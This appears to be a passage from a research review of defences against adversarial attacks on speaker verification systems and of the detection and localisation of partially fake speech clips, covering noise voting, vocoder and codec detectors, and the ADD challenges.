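The group tested this on 10,000 VoxCeleb1 trials with a residual-network verifier, whose threshold they had set on 27,720 other trials. The attacker in the main test knows the verifier completely but doesn't know about the defence. With 50 noisy copies and an attack at ε = 5, the error rates in per cent were as follows, where σ sets the strength of the noise:

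| Defence | False acceptances, no attack | False rejections, no attack | False acceptances, attack | False rejections, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.24 | 2.56 | 71.83 | 74.92 |
| Gaussian filter | 1.88 | 3.04 | 56.86 | 62.22 |
| Median filter | 0.98 | 19.55 | 6.30 | 40.80 |
| Voting, σ=30 | 2.16 | 3.32 | 10.62 | 16.78 |
| Voting, σ=60 | 2.14 | 4.95 | 4.63 | 10.74 |
| Voting, σ=120 | 1.61 | 8.12 | 2.54 | 12.18 |

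Voting with noise at σ = 60 stops most of the attacks, with a modest rise in the number of genuine speakers rejected. Stronger noise lets in fewer impostors but rejects more genuine speakers, probably because noise makes any two recordings look less alike. Voting over about ten noisy copies gave most of the benefit.

The group then tested an attacker who knows about the voting and computes the perturbation against the original and its K noisy copies together. This takes about K + 1 times as much computation, so they used only five copies, with σ = 60, ε = 5 and five attack steps. The false acceptance rate rose from 10.66% to 13.29%, and the false rejection rate from 24.68% to 27.75%. Increasing the number of steps beyond about ten helped the attacker little.

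The starting figures are worse than those in the table because the average includes the attacked recording's score. That score makes up a sixth of the average with five noisy copies, but less than 2% with 50.

Wu and colleagues attribute the small effect of the attacker's knowledge to randomness. The attacker can't know which noise the system will add, so the computed slopes are only approximately right. But averaging the slopes over many random draws could help an attacker, as it could against diffusion purifiers, and an attack with five copies and a few steps is a weak version of this. The average score over many copies is also less random than a single noisy score, so an attacker with enough computing power should find it easier to predict.

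Later evidence gives more reason to doubt the voting defence. In the 2026 tests of purifiers by Bai and colleagues, added noise mostly failed against informed attackers. Their attack, with 50 steps and a budget of 30, was far stronger than the one in the voting paper, and they didn't average over several copies. Their result therefore doesn't refute the voting defence, but Lee's group's small case study is not enough to show that the defence would survive such an attack.

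### Combining several comparisons

By 2023, several teams were comparing scores in different ways. *The defender's perspective on automatic speaker verification* (Wu, Kang and colleagues, 2023) describes two verifiers, one exposed to attackers and one hidden from them, that should disagree about adversarial recordings. It also covers *LMD* (2022), which uses a trained network to choose which parts of the spectrogram to hide, then compares the scores before and after hiding them.

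In *Scalable Ensemble-based Detection Method against Adversarial Attacks for speaker verification*, Wu, Kuo and colleagues (2023) measured how much a recording's score shifted after each of six changes. Three changes rebuilt the recording with a neural network (the vocoders Parallel WaveGAN and HiFi-GAN, and the audio compressor EnCodec), and three added random noise at different strengths. The group fitted a statistical model, a Gaussian mixture, to the shifts of genuine recordings and flagged any recording whose combination of shifts was unlikely under that model.

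At a 1% false alarm rate, the ensemble caught 98.63% of attacks, against 97.51% for Parallel WaveGAN alone. The gap was wider at a 0.01% rate, where the ensemble caught 95.15% and Parallel WaveGAN caught 86.33%. At that rate, the bank with 10,000 recordings would get about one false alarm. However, the attack budget was 15, which made these perturbations easier to detect than those in the bank example. The 0.01% threshold is also hard to set precisely, because only about four genuine recordings exceeded it if the group used all 37,720 trials, as in the vocoder study.

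The same experiment raises a question about the 2021 paper's explanation that the vocoder works because it has learned what real speech sounds like. Adding the weakest of the three noises, which requires no trained network, caught 97.16% of attacks at a 1% false alarm rate, almost as many as the vocoder. Two speech-enhancement networks, which also learn what clean speech sounds like, caught only 44.84% and 34.90%. Disturbing the perturbation without changing the voice seems to matter more, and a little random noise does that well.

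### Neural codecs

A neural codec is a network that compresses audio for storage or transmission. It replaces each short stretch of sound with entries from a learned list of codes, then rebuilds the waveform from them. *Neural Codec-based Adversarial Sample Detection for Speaker Verification* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2024), a paper from Lee's group, uses 15 versions of six codecs in place of the vocoder, on the reasoning that compression should discard a perturbation too faint to hear.

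The best, a version of the Descript Audio Codec (DAC), detected 97.90% of attacks at ε = 10 and 90.97% at ε = 5, with a 1% false alarm rate. It missed about half as many attacks as the vocoder at both values of ε. Unlike the vocoder, it also removed much of the perturbation, lowering the EER at ε = 10 from 90.57% to 29.31%.

At ε = 15, DAC alone detected 99.32% of attacks, compared with 98.63% for the ensemble. The paper calls this a large margin. The difference is only 0.69 percentage points, but DAC missed about half as many attacks. It also needs only one extra copy of each recording, while the ensemble needs six.

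The choice of codec made a great difference. The version of EnCodec in this 2024 study caught only 31.83% of attacks at ε = 10, while the ensemble study had reported 95.90% for EnCodec at ε = 15. The larger ε is unlikely to explain such a gap. This version compressed speech heavily, to 1.5 kilobits per second, which probably distorted genuine voices too much for the scores to separate them from attacks.

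In 2025, independent researchers Bai and colleagues tested the same comparison using a diffusion model that restores masked spectrograms. They detected attacks by how much the verification score changed after restoration, |s − s′|. With ECAPA-TDNN as the verifier, this method caught 96.9% of attacks at a 5% false alarm rate. Replacing the diffusion model with any of three codecs, including DAC, lowered that to between 45.4% and 65.8% in the same test.

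The study put those codecs at a disadvantage by retraining them on the same small speech collection as its own model. The verifier could barely recognise speech that had passed through them, with EERs of 33.0% to 51.4% even without an attack. The test therefore shows that codecs need a lot of training data, which matters little to a defender who can download a trained one. In the 2026 study, Bai and colleagues used the published version of SpeechTokenizer, one of the three codecs, and it detected 95.95% of attacks at a 1% false alarm rate.

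Every method in that later comparison caught at least 93.4% of attacks at this rate. Plain random noise caught 94.55%, and the best learned noise predictor caught the most, at 96.60%. The comparison used a much better verifier than the group's and a 50-step attack, so the basic finding that adversarial scores change more than genuine ones looks solid.

### Attackers who know about the detector

All these detection rates are for attacks that don't try to evade the detector. The vocoder paper left attacks by someone who knows about the detector to future work, but neither the ensemble paper nor the codec paper tests them.

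An informed attacker needs a recording that scores high both before and after processing. The attacker can look for one by maximising s − λ|s − s′|, where s and s′ are the scores before and after processing and λ sets the weight given to avoiding detection. A vocoder is a neural network, so the attacker can compute gradients through it. This is harder with a codec that uses a list of codes, because its output jumps from one code to another, but the attacker can approximate the gradients.

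Bai and colleagues partly tested this in their 2026 study. They computed attacks through each purifier, then scored the same recordings without it. The attacks that beat the plain-noise purifier failed almost completely once it was removed, with an EER of 2.40%, so a detector that relied on the original score would have rejected most of these impostors. Attacks on AudioPure did nearly as much damage after the purifier was removed, when the EER was 8.60%. None of the attacks targeted both scores, so the results probably understate what an attacker could do against a detector.

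Chen (2022) proposed a different kind of detector in *On the Detection of Adaptive Adversarial Attacks in Speaker Verification Systems*. Chen noticed that adversarial perturbations spread across the whole recording, including the pauses, where ordinary speech has very little high-frequency energy. The detector finds the moment with the least high-frequency energy and flags the recording if even that moment has too much. Against FAKEBOB, an attack that needs only the verifier's scores, it raised no false alarms and missed at most 0.053% of attacks on two older types of verifier.

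Chen then considered attackers who know the rule. They can make the perturbation weaker, but that also weakens the attack and leaves it vulnerable to added noise. They can also leave one short moment untouched, so the minimum stays low. Chen proposes measuring the second-lowest moment instead, which works until the attacker leaves two moments untouched. He describes this as a game that continues as long as each side can learn the other's methods.

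Wang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *FraudWhistler*, report that their detector's accuracy fell from 98.7% to 84% in the worst case against an attacker who adapted to it. Accuracy reflects both missed attacks and false alarms, so these figures aren't comparable with the detection rates above. They suggest that a detector can keep much of its value against an informed attacker, but that testing it only against uninformed ones can make it look far better than it is.

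Lee's group also fed its adversarial recordings directly into the verifier. *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attack Detection* (2025) deals with attacks that reach the system through a loudspeaker and a microphone. Such a perturbation has to work even after the loudspeaker, room and microphone have altered the sound. It may therefore also work after the recording passes through a vocoder, which could make it harder to detect by comparing scores.

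## How did the group detect fake speech, including short fake clips in real recordings?

An adversarial perturbation usually covers a whole recording, but an attacker can also replace only the words that matter. The result, called partially fake audio, is a real recording with a short fake clip inserted. *Partially Edited Audio* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which changing one word turns "I won the election" into "I stole the election". In 2022, Lee's group built a detector for such recordings that learns to mark where the fake clip starts and ends.

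### Why short clips are hard to detect

An ordinary anti-spoofing model gives each recording a single score. If half a second of a five-second recording is fake, the other nine tenths are genuine speech in the right voice, which pulls the score towards "genuine". A training label of "fake" also doesn't show which part is fake, so the model may learn a shortcut, a pattern that happens to separate real from fake recordings in the training data but not elsewhere.

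Two teams measured the problem of short fake clips in real recordings in April 2021. For *Half-Truth*, Yi, Bai and colleagues (2021) edited Mandarin sentences by replacing a name, place, organisation or time, or by swapping a word for its opposite. They synthesised the whole edited sentence, because whole sentences sound more natural than single words, then cut out the new word and pasted it over the old one in the real recording.

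In *An Initial Investigation for Detecting Partially Spoofed Audio* (2021), Zhang, Wang and colleagues built PartialSpoof, an English dataset, from the logical-access data of ASVspoof 2019. They swapped random stretches of real and fake speech without regard to meaning and searched for the best point for each join.

Both teams tested an LCNN, one of the designs that Lee's group had attacked in 2019. Its EERs, in per cent, were:

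| Training fakes | Half-Truth, whole fakes | Half-Truth, partial fakes | ASVspoof 2019, whole fakes | PartialSpoof, partial fakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole | 0.11 | 38.12 | 2.65 | 15.96 |
| Partial | 0.65 | 4.50 | 5.38 | 6.19 |

A model trained on partly fake recordings can detect both partly and fully fake speech, but one trained only on fully fake recordings does badly on partly fake ones. The 4.50% error rate was low partly because the training and test clips came from the same synthesiser. It rose to 9.62% when the test clips came from a different one.

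Zhang and colleagues also had their models classify each short segment separately. A model trained only with labels for whole recordings had a segment-level EER of 40.20%. Training with a label for every segment cut it to 16.21%. The group's method also relies on training a model with information about where the fake speech is.

### The ADD 2022 challenge

ADD 2022, the first Audio Deep Synthesis Detection challenge, included a track on partially fake audio. Its training and development data contained 5,319 real recordings and 45,367 entirely fake ones, but no partial fakes, according to Yi, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *ADD 2022*. Teams also received an "adaptation set" of 1,052 partial fakes, with no genuine recordings. The test set had 100,625 unlabelled recordings, and the inserted clips could be synthetic or come from other real speech.

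Most entries did little better than guessing. The average EER was 37.9% across the 27 teams and the organisers' six baseline systems, and the best baseline had an EER of 45.8%. Three teams got below 10%. Lee's group came second with 7.9%, behind a team with 4.8% and ahead of one with 9.4%.

Wu, Kuo and colleagues (2022), in *Partially Fake Audio Detection by Self-Attention-Based Fake Span Discovery*, describe attacks that insert short fake clips into real recordings as "brand new", and the group's 2023 overview repeats the phrase. That is wrong, because the Half-Truth and PartialSpoof datasets had appeared in 2021. Yi, the first author of *Half-Truth*, also led the report on the ADD 2022 challenge, which cites Half-Truth when explaining partially fake audio. The group's narrower claim, that ADD 2022 was the first challenge to include detecting such audio, seems correct.

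### Teaching a model to find the clip

The group first had to make its own training data. It inserted clips into real recordings from three sources:

- the fake recordings that the organisers had supplied
- other real recordings
- real recordings rebuilt with Griffin-Lim and WORLD, two traditional vocoders

Because clips from the second source are real speech, a model can't detect them just by recognising synthetic speech. It has to rely on the joins and on differences between each clip and the audio around it.

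The detector is a modified SENet. It takes a mel-spectrogram and produces a list of features for each of 501 frames, which cover about four seconds of speech if the recording has the usual 16,000 samples per second. A self-attention layer then recalculates each frame's features using all the others. This suits the task because a fake clip may sound normal by itself and stand out only against the rest of the recording.

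The network has two outputs. One pools the frames and classifies the whole recording as real or fake. The other gives each frame a score for being the start of the fake clip and another for being its end. Wu and colleagues call this second task fake span discovery and borrowed it from question-answering software that marks the passage of a document containing the answer.

Training minimises the sum of two losses:

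L = L_qa + L_af

L_af is the anti-spoofing loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. L_qa is the loss for locating the clip:

L_qa = −log p_start(s) − log p_end(e)

Here s and e are the fake clip's true start and end frames. The model converts its 501 start scores into probabilities that add up to 1, and p_start(s) is the probability it assigns to the true start. It does the same for the end. Real recordings contain no fake clip, so only L_af applies to them.

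If the model gives the true start a probability of 0.5 and the true end 0.25, L_qa is 0.69 + 1.39, or about 2.08, using natural logarithms. A model that gave all 501 frames equal probability would have an L_qa of 2 × log 501, or about 12.4. An even guess between real and fake gives an L_af of only 0.69. Early in training, locating the clip therefore contributes about 18 times as much to the loss on a fake recording as labelling the recording does, which strongly pushes the network to learn to locate the clip.

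The formula allows for one start and one end per recording, so a recording with two fake clips would need a different loss or an additional rule.

### What the results measure

Without the start-and-end task, the group's models had EERs of about 40% on the adaptation set. The group didn't try them on the test set, to save its limited submissions. The models in the main experiments, which used both the task and self-attention, had EERs between 11.1% and 22.1% on the test set.

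The figures come from different data, but this probably doesn't exaggerate the improvement. Cai, Wang and Li (2022) later tested several detectors on both sets in *Waveform Boundary Detection for Partially Spoofed Audio*, and all of them did worse on the test set. A bigger doubt is whether the 40% models were also trained on recordings with inserted clips, which Wu and colleagues don't make clear. If they weren't, some of the gain came from the new training data, which made a large difference in the Half-Truth experiments.

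The evidence for self-attention is clearer because the group evaluated the model on the test set both with and without the self-attention layer. Adding the layer cut the EER from 23.6% to 14.3% in one setting and from 22.0% to 17.9% in another, which used a longer analysis window for the spectrogram.

The group also added noise, simulated room echo and telephone-style compression to the training recordings, which helped in most settings. The clips rebuilt with vocoders made results worse in nine of 12 settings without these distortions, but better in eight of 12 when the distortions were added.

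The best single model had an EER of 11.1%. This was the lowest of about 50 test-set results, so it was probably partly luck. In one case, lengthening the analysis window from 640 to 768 samples raised the EER from 11.2% to 22.1%. Averaging the scores of five models gave the final EER of 7.9%.

All these figures measure the real-or-fake decision. A model that detected a fake recording but marked the wrong word would have the same EER as one that marked the clip exactly. The group did not report how precisely its model located clips, so the paper shows that learning to locate them can help detection, but not that the model locates them well.

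The winning team fine-tuned XLS-R, a large self-supervised speech model, to make the real-or-fake decision without the location task, and reached 4.8%. In their 2023 overview, Wu and colleagues conclude that features from such models are extremely helpful.

Cai and colleagues combined the two ideas in a network that labels each frame according to whether it lies near a join. Its EER was 6.58% with features from wav2vec 2.0 and 15.76% with ordinary spectral features. Lee's group had reached 11.1% with features of the latter kind, so its design seems to have made good use of weak features, but switching to better features reduced the error more than the design did.

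### From detecting clips to locating them

The next challenge, ADD 2023, scored location directly. Yi, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *ADD 2023*, give the formula:

Score = 0.3 × sentence accuracy + 0.7 × segment F1

Sentence accuracy is the share of recordings that a system correctly classifies as real or fake. F1 combines precision, the share of the audio marked as fake that is fake, with recall, the share of the fake audio that the system marks. Yi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in a later article also titled *ADD 2023*, report that the test set contained 20,000 real recordings and 30,000 partial fakes, a third of which came from a network that edits speech. Some of the other partial fakes had two inserted clips.

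*The DKU-DUKEECE System for the Manipulation Region Location Task of ADD 2023* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes the winning system, which scored 67.13% against an average of 48.82%. Its sentence accuracy was 82.23%, but its F1 was only 60.66%. The system found joins well, but finding a join isn't enough to tell which side of it is fake. The classifier trained to identify the fake side had a near-perfect F1 on the development data but only about 34% on the test data.

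They used rules drawn from the training set to choose which segment to mark as fake. If the system found three segments, it marked the middle one as fake. If it found two and the classifier was unsure, it marked the shorter one. These rules suit recordings made by inserting a short clip. If an attacker faked the beginning and end of a sentence and kept the middle, the system would mark the real middle as fake and miss the fake parts.

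Newer systems locate clips much more precisely on familiar data. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe one in *Spoof Localization as Boundary Regression*. Like the system from Lee's group, it predicts start and end times directly, but it doesn't round them to the nearest frame, and it can mark several clips. On PartialSpoof, the predicted times were off by about 9 milliseconds on average. The system matched about 94% of the fake clips, where a match meant that the predicted and actual clips overlapped for at least half of the total time they covered together.

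Their results also show that the EER is a poor measure of how well a system locates fake speech, even when every 20-millisecond slice is scored. Another version of the system had a slightly lower EER, 4.92% rather than 5.00%, but matched only 80.6% of the fake stretches. *Temporal Anchors and Editing Sensitivity in Partial Speech Spoofing* (2026) likewise warns that a lower EER does not prove that a system finds boundaries more accurately.

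Unfamiliar data remain a serious problem. In *Robust Localization of Partially Fake Speech*, Luong, Rimon and colleagues (2025) tested a published system that had an EER of 7.61% on PartialSpoof, which it was trained on. Its EER rose to 27.59% on Half-Truth and 43.25% on LlamaPartialSpoof, a newer English dataset. With the threshold fixed at 0.5, the system caught 99% of the fake audio in Half-Truth, but only a quarter of the audio it marked as fake was fake.

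Xiao and colleagues found the same weakness in 2026. The systems they compared had EERs between 24% and 45% on LlamaPartialSpoof when they had not been trained on it. Further training on part of that dataset cut the EER of the best version of their own system from 33.84% to 1.31% on all the test recordings. The clips are evidently detectable, but a defender needs the right kind of examples for training, which attackers have no reason to provide.

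Newer editing methods also make partial fakes harder to detect. Detectors rely heavily on the joins in older partial fakes, and Wu and colleagues had already complained in their overview that the joins in ADD 2022 were not hidden well enough. According to the 2026 survey by Zhang and colleagues, newer editing models generate the replacement words to fit the speech on both sides, which largely removes the clues at the joins. Some also rebuild the entire recording, so even the unedited words pass through a neural network. Whether a detector should mark those words depends on its purpose. A court may want to know whether the recording was processed at all, while a listener may care only about the changed words.

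Labelling errors in a dataset can distort results. Xiao and colleagues noticed unusually large errors in the end times that models predicted on PartialEdit, a dataset made with neural editing. They compared the edited files with the originals and found that the labelled start matched the edit in 92% of files, but the labelled end matched in only 37%. Correcting the labels lowered the EERs of two systems from over 7% to about 1% or less. These low EERs also show that models can learn to detect neural edits when trained on them.

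### Combined systems and neural codecs

Lee's and Meng's laboratories also worked on recordings that are fake throughout. In 2022 they entered a challenge on spoofing-aware speaker verification, in which one system must accept the enrolled speaker's live voice and reject other people and fakes of that speaker. One of the group's entries merged information from several anti-spoofing models into a single score, then combined that score with those from several speaker verifiers. This let the system use strong existing models both to detect fakes and to verify speakers.

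In 2024, Wu, Yuan Tseng and Lee released CodecFake, a dataset for detecting fakes from speech generators built on neural codecs. They made it by passing real speech through a range of codecs, which takes much less computation than running a speech generator for every recording. Anti-spoofing models trained on the usual datasets failed to detect speech from codec-based generators, and training on CodecFake improved them considerably. Its successor, CodecFake+ (2025), covers more codecs and adds test speech from actual generators, which is closer to what an attacker would use.
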